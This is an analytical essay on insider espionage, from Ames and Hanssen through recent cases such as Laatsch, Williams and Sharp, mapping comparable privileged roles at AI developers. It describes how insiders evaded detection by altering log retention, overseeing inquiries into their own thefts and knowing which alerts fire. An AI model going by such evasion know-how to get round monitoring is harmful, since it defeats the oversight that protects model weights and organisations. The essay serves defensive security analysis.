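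The weakness of this theory is that most secret operations involve mistakes, so an analyst who looks for one will probably find it. The number of failures was better evidence than the details of any single case. In an invented example, an agency runs 30 operations, each with a 30% chance of failing within a year through its own mistakes, independently of the others. The agency should expect about nine failures, and the chance of 20 or more is about 1 in 27,000. If it sees 20, it should look for a common cause, even if it can find a mistake in every file.

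The common cause of the losses could have been the KGB reading the CIA's messages rather than a mole. The agency reasonably tested for this in late 1985, and the KGB did not react. In January 1986 Ames's old division sharply restricted access to its Soviet cases. New cases then survived, and some officers later concluded that whatever had caused the losses was no longer a problem. But Ames had left for language training in October 1985. The new cases would probably have survived even if a mole was still working at the CIA, as long as he could not see them.

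Howard complicated matters because he had betrayed CIA operations. By mid-1988 the CIA had counted 16 recruited sources lost in 1985 and 1986. Howard had certainly known about three of them and might have known about seven more, but he could not have known about the other six. Those six were the strongest evidence that somebody or something else was to blame.

The KGB encouraged the CIA's doubts. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, the KGB set out in October 1985 to make the Americans think that the sources Ames had betrayed were safe, or that it had caught them without the help of a mole. It spread word among its own staff that Howard was mainly to blame. It also gave false explanations to people Ames had identified as working for the CIA, and later arrested them. One source already under arrest contacted somebody in the United States, so that the FBI would think he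 was in no trouble.

In June 1988 a KGB officer gave the CIA information suggesting that the KGB had caught five of the sources Ames betrayed because they or their CIA handlers had used poor tradecraft. This matched a theory the CIA had never quite given up, and its analysts spent much of the next two years on it. As early as late 1986 some investigators had recognised that the KGB's deceptions might form a pattern, but they did not conclude that the KGB was protecting a mole. The joint CIA and FBI unit finally made that argument in its March 1993 report.

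Ames offered an innocent explanation of his own in 1991, when he told the joint unit that he had left a safe unlocked. The story was true, and the CIA had cited him for the violation on 2 July 1985, less than three weeks after he gave the KGB the names.

Not all the false leads came from the KGB or from Ames. In October 1991 a CIA officer abroad reported that a supposed KGB contact had given him information about a mole, and the joint unit changed its priorities to pursue the lead. The officer had probably made the story up to advance his career or make money.

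The CIA was also reluctant to suspect its own people. In 1986 a presidential advisory board that had reviewed the Howard case criticised the Soviet division for being unable to "think the unthinkable", that an officer of the clandestine service might be a spy. Casey was angry and demanded a change of attitude, but this seems to have had little effect on the search. The four-person team the CIA set up that October compared the lost cases but drew up no formal list of suspects. When the joint unit made a list in 1991, it found 198 CIA employees with access to the cases and picked out 29 for priority attention, including Ames.

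Some managers gave another reason for not pushing the search harder: they knew they were suspects themselves and did not want to seem to be influencing it. This was a real difficulty, since the people with the most authority over the lost cases were also among those who could have betrayed them. The CIA Inspector General did not accept it as an excuse, and pointed out that the agency could have given the job to a senior official who was not a suspect.

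### The FBI's missing list

The FBI learned in late 1986 that the KGB had arrested Motorin and Martynov. It formed a task force of six agents, code-named ANLACE, to find out how the KGB had discovered them and whether the FBI had a mole. The agents started by trying to list everyone who had known about the two men. They found that as many as 250 employees at the Washington Field Office alone probably had. The FBI's document controls were so poor, and its staff had ignored the need-to-know rule so often, that the task force could not establish who across the bureau had had access.

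So the FBI investigated none of them. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General found that the agents did not check whether anyone on their partial list had unexplained money, unreported contacts with Soviets or a drinking problem. They mostly looked for explanations outside the FBI, especially at the CIA. In September 1987 they reported that they had found no evidence of a current mole in the FBI. The report did not mention that they had hardly looked for one, or that the CIA was losing its own Soviet sources at the same time.

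The FBI could not trust any list of names to be complete, which was a worse problem than having 250 names to check. The joint unit at the CIA later started with 198 names and identified Ames. Hanssen had learned much of what he sold while working in the Soviet Analytical Unit at headquarters, so a search confined to the field office could have missed him. Poor document control let him see the files and then hid the fact that he had seen them. According to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General, he knew there was little risk that anyone would trace the loss of the FBI's most important sources to him.

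By 1988, the FBI's counterintelligence experts were convinced that a mole had caused the losses of 1985 and 1986. But the bureau's study of more than 50 failed operations, finished that November, was equivocal about a mole in the FBI and suggested that one at the CIA was more likely. The joint unit's 1993 report had a similar bias. It listed about 40 CIA employees with access to the lost cases but included no such list for the FBI.

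Each agency also had only part of the evidence. They met regularly about their losses from 1986 to 1988, but the CIA did not give the FBI free access to its operational files, and the FBI did not press for a joint investigation. The CIA Inspector General supported the view of senior managers at both agencies that the Ames case was a model of cooperation, but that view fits only the period after the FBI took over the case in 1993. Even in 1992, when the unit already had strong evidence against Ames, its senior member wrote, "We have not briefed the FBI in any formal manner".

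In August 1990 the FBI missed a chance to investigate Hanssen himself. His brother-in-law, Mark Wauck, an FBI agent, had heard that Hanssen's wife found $5,000 in unexplained cash in a dresser drawer. Wauck reported this and other suspicious incidents to a supervisor in Chicago. The two men later remembered the conversation very differently, but the inspectors think Wauck said enough to justify some follow-up. The supervisor dismissed the concerns, and no rule required him to pass them on.

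After Ames's arrest the FBI searched for another mole, reportedly an even more damaging one, and decided early on that he worked for the CIA. The inspectors consider its first choice of suspect understandable given what it knew then, but sticking with him was harder to justify. The investigation found no conclusive evidence against him, some senior FBI managers doubted he was the right target, and the bureau had information suggesting that the mole might be an FBI employee. It also had good reason to know that its agents could be spies, because it caught one, Earl Pitts, working for Russia in the same period.

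Even so, the managers often deferred to the investigators, and the squad was too committed to its theory to consider others seriously. The FBI sent the Justice Department a 70-page report that presented the CIA officer as a mole without mentioning the managers' doubts. The bureau did not open even a preliminary inquiry into any of its own employees until it received the information that identified Hanssen. The inspectors later recommended a permanent unit to look for moles inside the FBI.

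## Whether the post explains the long escape

Ames spied for almost nine years before the FBI arrested him, and more than 21 years passed between Hanssen's first approach to the Soviets and his arrest. Their posts would explain these long escapes only if spies in security posts lasted longer than other spies, and did so because of those posts. It would also matter if such posts attracted spies or turned loyal staff into them, because an agency would then have more spies to catch.

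Testing these claims takes more than three cases. The Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC), which the Pentagon set up after the arrest of the Navy spy John Walker in 1985, keeps a database of Americans who have committed espionage. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) uses it to study 209 people, most of them convicted of espionage or a related crime. It groups them by when they began: 68 before 1980, 74 in the 1980s and 67 between 1990 and 2015.

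### Which jobs the spies held

Sixty of the 209 (29%) worked in communications or intelligence when they began. That share fell from 37% in the earliest group to 31% in the 1980s and 18% after that. The others included technicians, scientists and administrators and, in the latest group, a truck driver, a pizza parlour clerk and a taekwondo instructor. Sixty-two of the 209 had no security clearance at the time, and about a third of those relied on an accomplice who had one.

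These figures do not show whether security posts produce more spies than other jobs. Herbig's category groups a Navy radio operator with a CIA counterintelligence officer, and she does not say how many loyal people worked in each field. If 29% of everyone with access to secrets worked in communications and intelligence, those jobs would be no more prone to espionage than the rest.

According to Herbig, a person needs five things to commit espionage: an opportunity, the idea, a motive, weak inner restraints and weak outer ones. A counterintelligence post plainly supplies the opportunity, but it is doubtful whether it supplies the motive, at least in Hanssen's case. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General describes a fascination with spying that began when he was young. He collected a Walther PPK pistol, a Leica camera and a shortwave radio, and opened a Swiss bank account.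 That fascination could have drawn him to both counterintelligence and espionage. If so, his volunteering to spy for the GRU eight months after joining a counterintelligence squad does not show that the work corrupted him.

Cuba's agents usually decided to spy before they took the jobs they spied from. Cuban intelligence recruited Kendall Myers, a teacher of international relations, and told him to look for work in Washington with access to secrets, perhaps at the CIA or the State Department. It recruited Marta Velazquez in 1983, when she was a graduate student. She befriended Montes the next year, recruited her and travelled with her to Cuba for training. A security post might appeal to such people because it is useful for spying, but Myers and Velazquez spied without one.

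### How long they lasted

The authorities intercepted 54 of the 209 people in Herbig's study before they had passed on anything. Another 38 spied for less than a year, 61 for one to five years, and 56, including Ames, Hanssen and Montes, for five years or more.

Herbig does not break these durations down by occupation, so one cannot tell from her published figures whether people in security posts lasted longer. Comparing her three groups gives only weak evidence that they did. The proportion who lasted at least five years fell from 37% to 26% to 18%, almost exactly in step with the proportion who worked in communications or intelligence, but these are only three data points, and much else changed over the same period. In the 1980s many young servicemen tried to sell secrets and failed. After 1990 the authorities increasingly treated leaks and illegal exports as espionage, and the latest group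 includes some of these cases.

Some of the decline in long spying careers, which Herbig calls heartening, probably appears only because her records stop in 2015. They cannot include anyone who began in 2005 and lasted 20 years. Suppose people began spying at a steady rate over the 25 years from 1990. A spy who lasts two years will be in the records if he starts in the first 23 years, but one who lasts 20 must start in the first five. The records would then contain 92% of the two-year spies and only 20% of the 20-year ones. The earliest group is hardly affected, because even a 20-year spy who began in 1979 would have been caught by 1999.

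PERSEREC could do better with its existing database, which records both the job and the duration for most of these people. Someone would have to separate the security staff from the radio operators and analysts, and outside researchers cannot do this because the database is restricted to official use.

Individual cases can at least show whether a spy needs a security post to avoid detection for a long time. This table compares Ames, Hanssen and Montes with three spies who also went undetected for a long time but never worked in counterintelligence.

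| Spy | Main job while spying | Years from start to end | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall Myers | State Department analyst on Europe | About 30 | FBI search for a spy at the department |
| Hanssen | FBI counterintelligence, then liaison | 21, about 9 of them active | Information from the Russian side |
| Marta Velazquez | Lawyer at several government agencies | About 19 | Montes named her after her own arrest |
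| John Walker | Navy radioman handling ciphers | About 18 | His former wife told the FBI |
| Montes | DIA analyst | About 17 | FBI investigation |
| Ames | CIA counterintelligence and Soviet operations | About 9 | Joint CIA and FBI inquiry |

Ames knew more about catching spies than any of the others but lasted the shortest time. Myers, who lasted the longest, had no security role. He memorised documents or took notes, and he rarely brought papers home. When he did, he returned them the next morning. His wife Gwendolyn, who never had a clearance, typed up the material and sometimes passed it on by swapping shopping carts with a Cuban agent in a supermarket.

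The durations depend on which start and end dates are used. PERSEREC gives Walker 20 years, but he first went to the Soviets in 1967 and the FBI arrested him in 1985. Herbig gives Velazquez 30 years because her indictment became public only in 2013, though she had resigned from her government job and moved to Sweden in 2002. The 30 years for Myers include about seven before he had a State Department post with access to secrets. Hanssen's 21 years include two long gaps in his spying, when investigators could still have found him but he was leaving much less evidence.

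Walker is also a borderline case. His work with ciphers was a security job in a loose sense, since ciphers protect a navy's messages, but it gave him no insight into how the FBI looked for spies. After he left the Navy in 1976, he kept spying by using other people who still had access.

The table suggests that good handling by the foreign intelligence service may also explain long careers. Myers, Velazquez and Montes all worked for Cuba, and none of them spied mainly for money. The Cubans trained Velazquez and Montes in secure communications and gave them practice polygraphs. They gave Montes and the Myerses the same model of shortwave radio for receiving coded messages. Three agents are too few to prove that this handling kept them from being caught sooner, but it is a more plausible explanation than a security post, since none of them held one.

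### Why famous cases mislead

People know about Ames and Hanssen partly because they lasted long enough to do enormous damage. That makes them a poor sample for finding out what helps a spy last, because it leaves out spies who were caught early.

The distortion can be large even if a security post does nothing to protect a spy. Suppose 100 spies hold security posts and 900 work elsewhere, and investigators have a 20% chance of catching each one in a given year. About 13% of each group will remain uncaught after nine years, or 13 in security posts and 121 elsewhere. If half of those 13 do enough damage to become famous, compared with one in 20 of the others, there will be about seven famous spies from security posts and six from elsewhere. Security staff would then make up more than half of the famous spies but only a tenth of all spies.

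Walker, Myers and Velazquez are no better as a sample, since they too are on the list because they went undetected for so long. They show that a spy can survive for decades without a security post, but not that such a post doesn't help a spy avoid detection.

Selection can also work in the other direction. If some posts protect spies extremely well, the best-protected spies may never appear in any record. Herbig accepts that there are probably undiscovered spies, and no public data can show whether security staff are overrepresented among them.

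### What protected Hanssen

The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General attributed Hanssen's escape to long-standing faults in the FBI's counterintelligence work and internal security. Most of those faults would have protected any employee. In 25 years the FBI never gave him a polygraph test. It reinvestigated his background once, in 1996, and did not resolve the warning signs that came up. The inspectors say this cursory treatment was typical. He could also walk out of the building with Top Secret documents.

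Even Hanssen's last job reflected neglect more than privilege. His superiors sent him to the State Department because he had failed as a manager and they wanted him "out of the mainstream". Nobody wrote him a performance evaluation in his six years there. Many other agents whom the FBI wanted out of the way could have ended up with the same unsupervised access to case files.

Hanssen was often too careless for skill to explain his long escape. He once set up an FBI camera on a site he was using for exchanges with the GRU. He suggested that the KGB recruit his closest friend, a military attaché in Bonn, and he took a stripper with him on an official inspection trip to Hong Kong. In 1981 his wife found him in the basement reading a message from the GRU. By his own account, he then confessed to a priest, who told him that he did not have to turn himself in. His knowledge of FBI methods would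 not have protected him if his wife had gone to the FBI. Walker was similarly lucky for years, until his former wife reported him.

Still, the inspectors accept that Hanssen used his knowledge of counterintelligence and of the bureau's weak security to his advantage. The post may therefore have helped him avoid detection, but his long escape is weak evidence that it did, because the FBI was so bad at catching spies in general.

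A second invented example shows why. Suppose a lax agency has a 5% chance of catching a spy in any year, a strict one has a 40% chance, and a post that reveals the agency's methods halves either figure. At the lax agency, 60% of spies without the post and 78% of spies with it would last ten years, compared with 0.6% and 11% at the strict agency. The post would therefore make a spy about 18 times as likely to last ten years at the strict agency, but only 1.3 times as likely at the lax one. The FBI in Hanssen's time was much closer to the lax agency.

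This also limits how far the inspectors' verdict applies elsewhere. An organisation that reads its logs and checks its staff removes most of the faults that helped Hanssen avoid detection. An insider in its security function would still know how the checks work, and that knowledge is more useful when there are checks to avoid.

### Nathan Laatsch

Nathan Laatsch joined the DIA, Montes's old agency, in 2019 and became an IT specialist in its Insider Threat Division, which looks for employees who might betray the agency. Such a job would have been useful to Hanssen. In March 2025 Laatsch emailed a friendly foreign government, which press reports identify as Germany, and offered it secrets because he objected to the Trump administration.

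The email exposed Laatsch immediately. The FBI began its operation that same month after a tip, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Government Employee Arrested for Attempting to Provide Classified Information* (2025). To prove he was genuine, Laatsch had attached pictures of two of his government identity cards with his name and photograph blacked out. ALXnow's *Alexandria man pleads guilty to providing classified information to a foreign government* reports from the court records that other details he left visible on one card were enough to identify him. From then on, he was writing to an undercover FBI agent.

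In late April he copied documents by hand at his desk and carried the notes out in his socks and lunchbox. He typed them up, put nine documents on a thumb drive and left it in a park in Arlington, Virginia, on 1 May. Copying by hand leaves no record of a download or a printout, though he would have had to open the documents first. It was also slow, and many of the documents took him between 40 minutes and an hour each.

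His job did give him confidence. ClearanceJobs, a news site for people with security clearances, quotes a message of 10 May in which he said his employer could not easily open a case on him in secret because "my permissions to see that would need to be changed and I'd notice". He also thought he could avoid the "stupid mistakes" that others made once under investigation. By then the FBI had been investigating him for about two months. Like Hanssen, who kept checking the FBI's case system for his own name, he assumed that an investigation of him would leave a trace he could see.

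The FBI arrested him on 29 May, when he tried to transfer more than 20 further documents. He pleaded guilty on 26 August 2026. JNS's *Former US defense intelligence staffer pleads guilty* reports that under the plea agreement he will ask for at least 11 years in prison and prosecutors will ask for no more than 18. The court is due to sentence him on 27 January 2027.

ClearanceJobs compares Laatsch with Jonathan Toebbe, who offered US Navy nuclear secrets to Brazil in 2020. Toebbe had no role in catching insiders, yet he too boasted about escaping notice, and the government he approached also turned him in. On this evidence, Laatsch's post made no difference to how long he went undetected, though it might have if he had approached a government that wanted what he was offering.

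### Peter Williams

Peter Williams went undetected for much longer, and because he was senior, he was put in charge of people looking for the thief. He worked for Trenchant, a subsidiary of the US defence contractor L3Harris. Trenchant finds unknown flaws in software and sells the United States and its allies exploits, which are code that uses those flaws to break into devices. He had earlier worked for the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's electronic intelligence agency.

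In April 2022, Williams used the name John Taylor to contact Operation Zero, a Russian company that buys exploits and resells them to clients including the Russian government. Zetter Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything* reconstructs what followed, largely from court papers. Williams had "super user" access to Trenchant's secure network, so he could see all its data, activity and logs. The network was not connected to the internet, but he could copy material from it onto a phone or an external drive. Over about three years, he signed contracts worth more than $4 million for eight stolen components and collected about $1.3 million of that.

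Trenchant made Williams general manager in October 2024. That month the FBI told the company that some of its tools had reached a foreign broker, and the company opened an internal inquiry. Williams oversaw the person conducting it. Early in 2025 he told one of his developers by video call that the company suspected the developer of working for somebody else and was suspending him. The company later dismissed the developer, and colleagues told him it suspected him of stealing Chrome exploits. Lawfare reports that he called himself "a scapegoat". He worked on iPhones and said he had no access to the Chrome exploits.

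The public record does not show that Williams steered the inquiry towards this developer. Prosecutors say that he stood by while someone else took the blame, which is a less serious accusation than framing that person. But he had good reason to welcome a wrong answer, and every superior at Trenchant to whom the investigators could report shared that interest.

The FBI had meanwhile started its own investigation in November 2024, but Williams kept selling. In June 2025 he agreed to sell an eighth component for $500,000, and he sent it to the Russians days before he met FBI agents as a helpful witness. On 2 July he described to them the easiest way for an insider to take the code without setting off an alarm, which was the method he had used. When agents interviewed him again on 6 August, they let him keep playing the witness for about an hour. He confessed after they showed him his contracts,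 his payment records and evidence from his anonymous email accounts.

Three years and four months passed between his first contact with the buyer and his confession. He stayed free for ten months after the FBI first warned the company. The internal inquiry's mistake may account for some of those ten months, but the FBI was working independently for nine of them, so the effect was probably modest. The appearance of stolen code on the market first revealed the theft, and he could not control that from inside Trenchant.

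Williams pleaded guilty to two counts of theft of trade secrets and was sentenced in February 2026 to 87 months in prison. According to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, he admitted costing his employer $35 million. Prosecutors said the tools could have exposed millions of devices to attack. His lawyer replied that they were commercial products and that Williams had sold only those he thought least likely to cause harm. Zetter Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold Zero Days to Russian Buyer* reports that a judge later ordered him to pay Trenchant and L3Harris $10 million in restitution, instead of the $35 million prosecutors had sought.

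### Nickolas Sharp and Edward Snowden

Nickolas Sharp held a less senior job than Williams but interfered with the investigation more directly. He was a senior developer at Ubiquiti, an American maker of networking equipment, and had administrator credentials for its cloud servers. Federal prosecutors in New York said that in December 2020 he used them to copy gigabytes of confidential data and changed how long the company kept its logs. After Ubiquiti discovered the breach, he joined the team responding to it. While on that team, he sent the company an anonymous demand for 50 bitcoin, then worth about $1.9 million.

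Sharp had hidden his home internet address behind a commercial privacy service. His connection failed briefly during the theft and exposed the address when it came back. The FBI searched his home in March 2021, about three months after the theft. He denied everything. A few days later, he posed as a whistleblower and told the press that Ubiquiti had played down an attack by an outsider. The company's share price fell by about a fifth. The FBI arrested him that December, and in May 2023 a court sentenced him to six years in prison.

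Being on the response team let him watch the company's reaction and gave him a reason to be looking at the evidence, but it did not protect him when his internet connection failed. Changing the logs was potentially the most valuable thing his access allowed, because an administrator can sometimes ensure that no record remains. Hanssen could only hope that nobody would read the record of his searches.

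Edward Snowden, whose disclosures Herbig treats as one of five types of espionage, never joined an inquiry and did not try to stay hidden. He was a contractor working as a systems administrator in Hawaii for the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence service. Administrators had to move data and reach many parts of the network, which helped him collect documents far outside any single analyst's work. The House Intelligence Committee dated the start of his mass copying to the summer of 2012. In May 2013 he flew to Hong Kong and gave documents to journalists. In June he revealed his name, and US prosecutors charged him. Russia gave him asylum later that year and citizenship in 2022.

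The NSA failed to stop Snowden during roughly ten months of copying, but the case is weak evidence of how long he could have continued, because he chose when to end it. It is much better evidence of how much one administrator could take.

### Damage, inquiries and time

A post most clearly affects how much damage an insider can do, even in a short time. Ames did enormous harm at a single meeting in June 1985, and Snowden took less than a year to cause one of the largest losses in the NSA's history. The damage depends on the breadth of access, not on whether the job has "security" in its title. Walker never hunted spies, but his access to the Navy's cipher keys made him one of the most damaging spies of the Cold War. Laatsch had the job title most closely tied to security, but nothing he copied reached a foreign government.

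The Williams and Sharp cases are better evidence than those of Ames or Hanssen that an insider can corrupt an inquiry into his own crime. Williams supervised such an inquiry and Sharp worked on one, while Hanssen followed the hunt for him from outside and Ames only offered to set up a review of the cases he had betrayed. Williams and Sharp both worked for companies, where the managers and engineers who run a system are often the obvious people to investigate a breach of it. The two cases can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because they attracted attention for the very fact that the culprits were investigating themselves.

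The later cases add little support for the idea that such posts help spies avoid being caught for longer. Laatsch was in contact with what he took to be a foreign government for less than three months, and the FBI controlled all but the start of that contact. Sharp went about three months before the search of his home, Snowden about ten months and Williams a little over three years. None would be among the 56 people in Herbig's data who spied for at least five years. But an insider who began in 2022 and is still spying undetected would not appear in any list of cases, and his post might well be protecting him better than theirs did.

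Exposure often came from a source the insider could not monitor. A foreign government turned Laatsch in, a broker was selling Williams's stolen code, and somebody on the Russian side betrayed Hanssen. Walker and Velazquez, who had no security posts, were also exposed this way, so these cases don't show that such posts defeat internal checks and leave only external ones. But a post can help an insider evade only the checks he knows about, and Laatsch and Williams both misjudged how much they could see.

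## Who holds comparable positions at an AI developer

In 1983 Ames ran a CIA branch where one officer could see every agency operation involving Soviet intelligence officers. At an AI developer, comparable powers are divided among several jobs, none quite like his. These jobs differ in what their holders can read, what they can change, and whether they control any record of their own conduct. Hanssen could read widely in the FBI's case system but could not alter the log of his searches. Nickolas Sharp, an administrator at Ubiquiti, could change how long the company kept its logs. Sharp had what security staff call privileged access, which lets a person change systems, permissions or records as well as use them.

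Developers do not normally publish who holds which rights. The rows below on security engineers, insider-risk investigators and misuse investigators draw partly on job advertisements from Anthropic and OpenAI. The rest is based on how such systems usually work, and a particular developer may divide the powers more finely.

| Role | What the holder can usually read | What he can usually change | Record of his own conduct he may control |
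|---|---|---|---|
| Security engineer or incident responder | Security logs from across the company; copies of machines and accounts during an incident | Alarm rules, network blocks, account suspensions | The rules that would flag him; the written account of an incident |
| Insider-risk investigator | Colleagues' activity, open cases, interview notes | Which warning signs count and which alerts become cases | Alerts about himself, unless somebody else receives them |
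| Identity or key administrator | The list of who may use what; seldom the protected files | Accounts, group memberships, rules for releasing encryption keys | The history of permissions, if he also runs the system that stores it |
| Cluster or storage engineer | Files and running programs on the machines he maintains, possibly including weights | Software on those machines; where files go | Logs that originate on those machines |
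| Evaluation staff | Unreleased models' answers, test questions, results | Tests, scoring, which runs count | Notes and transcripts of how he ran a test |
| Misuse investigator | Customers' accounts and use of the models | Account bans, detection rules | The file on any account he investigated |

### Security engineers and investigators

Anthropic has advertised for a detection and response engineer to build systems that monitor for threats and to lead the response to incidents, "from external attacks to insider threats". The engineer would help decide what triggers an alert and then investigate the alerts. Combining these tasks makes sense because the person who built an alert knows best what it means, but that person also knows what it will miss. Ames knew that the CIA had stopped checking packages at the door, whereas this engineer would have helped choose the checks.

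For another security post, Anthropic favoured candidates who had protected software build and release pipelines and set up cloud access controls. An engineer with those duties may read few secrets, but his changes to a pipeline can affect every program that passes through it.

OpenAI's job posting *Security Engineer, Insider Threat Detection and Response* asks for experience with cloud infrastructure and familiarity with Kubernetes, software that many companies use to assign programs to machines in a cluster. A list of skills is weak evidence of what an employee can access, but the job presumably involves looking inside the clusters, and OpenAI states in a legal notice attached to the posting that the job's duties require access to protected systems.

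Insider-risk investigators do the work closest to what Ames did in 1983. Anthropic has advertised for an *Insider Risk Investigator, Technical and Human Intelligence* to run investigations from beginning to end, interview employees, work with the legal and personnel departments, and analyse logs from three kinds of monitoring system. The first gathers records from across the company, the second looks for sensitive data leaving it, and the third flags behaviour that is unusual for a given user.

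The investigator also helps develop the indicators that mark an employee as a possible risk, so he knows both what the company finds suspicious and whom it currently suspects. Need-to-know rules can't do much about this because his job requires that knowledge, as Ames's did. Nathan Laatsch wrongly thought his permissions at the DIA would show him any case against himself, but an investigator on a small corporate team that shares its cases might be able to see one.

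OpenAI's *Insider Risk Detection Engineer*, a posting that came down in April 2025, likewise combined investigation with building detection systems. More recently, the company has sought a *Cybersecurity and Technology Audit Leader* to check on such teams from outside those teams and help build an audit function "rather than inherit a traditional audit model". Nobody at the FBI read Hanssen's logs. An auditor who reads the security team's logs would provide that missing check, provided the team doesn't choose which logs the auditor sees.

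### Identity, keys and machines

In a typical arrangement, the developer stores an encrypted copy of the model's weights. A machine that needs the weights proves its identity to a key-management system, which releases the key if its rules allow. The machine then decrypts the weights into its memory and runs the model.

Identity administrators decide which people and machines are authorised, and encryption-key administrators set the rules for releasing keys. Storage engineers control where the encrypted copies of the weights are stored. Cluster engineers maintain the machines on which the weights are decrypted, though some hardware can hide a program's memory even from them.

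An identity administrator may never appear on a list of people with access to the weights, because he has no formal access. But he may be able to give an account that access and later remove it. The FBI's 1986 task force could not work out who had known about Motorin and Martynov. A developer with good identity records would do much better, but a list of who has access today would omit anyone who had it only for an hour last month. To find those people, an investigator would need the history of changes to the list, obtained from someone other than the administrator.

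Control over the logs is similarly divided. A machine usually writes a record of what happens on it and forwards a copy to a central store. The engineer who maintains the machine may influence what it writes, but he can't easily reach the copies already in the store. Whoever runs the store can reach those copies but can't easily influence what the machine writes. A developer that gives both jobs to the same few people, as a young company easily might, loses the protection the second copy was meant to provide.

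### Evaluations and misuse monitoring

Evaluation staff have less need for the weights, since they can usually query a model through an interface. But they often have access to a version without its normal safeguards, because refusals may make a model look less capable than it is.

Evaluators resemble Montes more than Ames or Hanssen. Montes had no part in catching spies, but senior officials relied on her to assess Cuba's forces. A developer's managers rely on evaluators in much the same way to tell them how dangerous a model is and what safeguards it needs. The records evaluators control are mainly about the model's conduct, and cover the evaluators' own work only in the notes and transcripts that show how they got a result. Colleagues can rerun a test if those notes and transcripts survive and the company keeps the exact version of the model.

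Anthropic has also sought to hire an investigator of large-scale misuse, including account fraud and distillation (training one model on another's answers). The investigator would combine public sources with internal data to identify the methods that capable adversaries use to get into Anthropic's systems. Someone who does this for a year will know which patterns of use attract attention and which do not, and both are equally useful to a rival.

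### Researchers and engineers

Security staff do not necessarily have the broadest access. Many researchers handle model weights every day because they need them to train a model further or study its internal workings. Even more people may have access to other secrets.

AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story, draws on five people familiar with the company's practices. They said that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access to the code could see details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred a thief, but AI agents can now search it for him. The five also said that much of the research documentation used to be kept on GitHub, a code-sharing service, and Slack, a messaging service.

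OpenAI replied that it holds much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository does not contain the model weights or other critical details of its models. One of the five sources agreed that the company has restricted access to sensitive work. The two accounts are fairly consistent. Ordinary engineers seem to have had wide access to code, as Hanssen did to case files, without necessarily being able to copy a model. That limit matters less if the thief is a rival that already has plenty of chips, because it might learn a lot from the code alone.

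Someone also has to decide who can access the separate repositories, and that job again falls to the administrators. AsiaOne reported, citing one source, that in August a senior executive, Thibault Sottiaux, reassigned a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to improving its security infrastructure. This may well close some of the gaps, but it probably also gives more people privileged access, at least while the work continues.

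Researchers may account for more undetected thefts than administrators simply because there are more of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 300 researchers and 20 administrators could copy the weights, and that one in a hundred of each would do it. Suppose also that log reviews catch 60% of the researchers who try but only 10% of the administrators, who can interfere with the logs. The developer should then expect 1.2 undetected thefts by researchers and 0.18 by administrators. An undetected thief is nearly seven times as likely to be a researcher as an administrator, even though any one administrator is more than twice as likely as any one researcher to steal the weights undetected.

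Suppose the developer improves its reviews until they catch 95% of thefts by researchers but still only 10% of thefts by administrators. The expected number of undetected thefts by researchers falls to 0.15, slightly below the figure for administrators. So a developer with loose controls gains more at first from cutting the number of people who can access the weights. The security staff become the bigger risk once it has done that and reviews its logs properly.

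### Cloud providers and contractors

Some of the people who maintain the machines work for another company. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a critical post on an online forum, argues that Anthropic's commitment to protect its weights against corporate espionage teams must cover any such teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. All three run large cloud businesses, and Google also trains its own frontier models.

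Hardly anyone at a cloud provider will have authorised access to a customer's weights. The critic's concern applies better to people who could reach the machines that process the weights, in person or remotely, but are not authorised to access the weights themselves. Staff who replace hardware or update the software that a customer's programs run on are in that position to some degree. It is hard for an outsider to judge how many such staff there are or how much the provider's controls restrict them.

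The provider can also help catch a dishonest administrator. It keeps its own records of what customers do on its machines, which a developer's staff can't edit. Logs outside Sharp's control could have helped his employer.

Contractors can often use a model without any access to its weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* gives an idea of the scale. It also reports that a route to several Anthropic models stayed open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, the route gave access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the filters that block dangerous biology. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, and nobody took weights or reached customer data. A contractor with an administrator's rights, as Snowden had, might be able to reach the weights.

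### Abdulrahman Alfozan

The best-known insider case at an AI developer involves a man with no known security role. Federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national, on 9 October 2026 for allegedly installing a hidden audio recording device at OpenAI. No court has yet tried the allegations. He had worked at OpenAI as an engineer since July 2025, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Combs (2026), in *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond*, reports that he came from Meta.

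Around 30 September, OpenAI personnel found a recorder wrapped in toilet paper in a USB port on the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. OpenAI determined that it had been there since about 28 September and that its contents were encrypted. Security cameras had filmed Alfozan near the room on several dates before the discovery, though he had no authority to enter it or attend meetings there. A still from 5 October shows a man whom prosecutors identify as Alfozan looking behind the television.

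OpenAI dismissed him on the day of his arrest. Prosecutors charged him only with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations, which carries a sentence of up to five years in prison (B.T., *Mand mistænkt for at ville aflytte OpenAI skal forblive anholdt*, 2026).

In later filings, prosecutors further allege that Alfozan was in regular contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, who tried to recruit him for a new AI venture, and that he used an AI tool meant for OpenAI's staff to look up executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. They also allege that he uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones, according to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026) reports their claim that a Saudi military official bought the tickets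 on which Alfozan's wife and infant son left the country in October.

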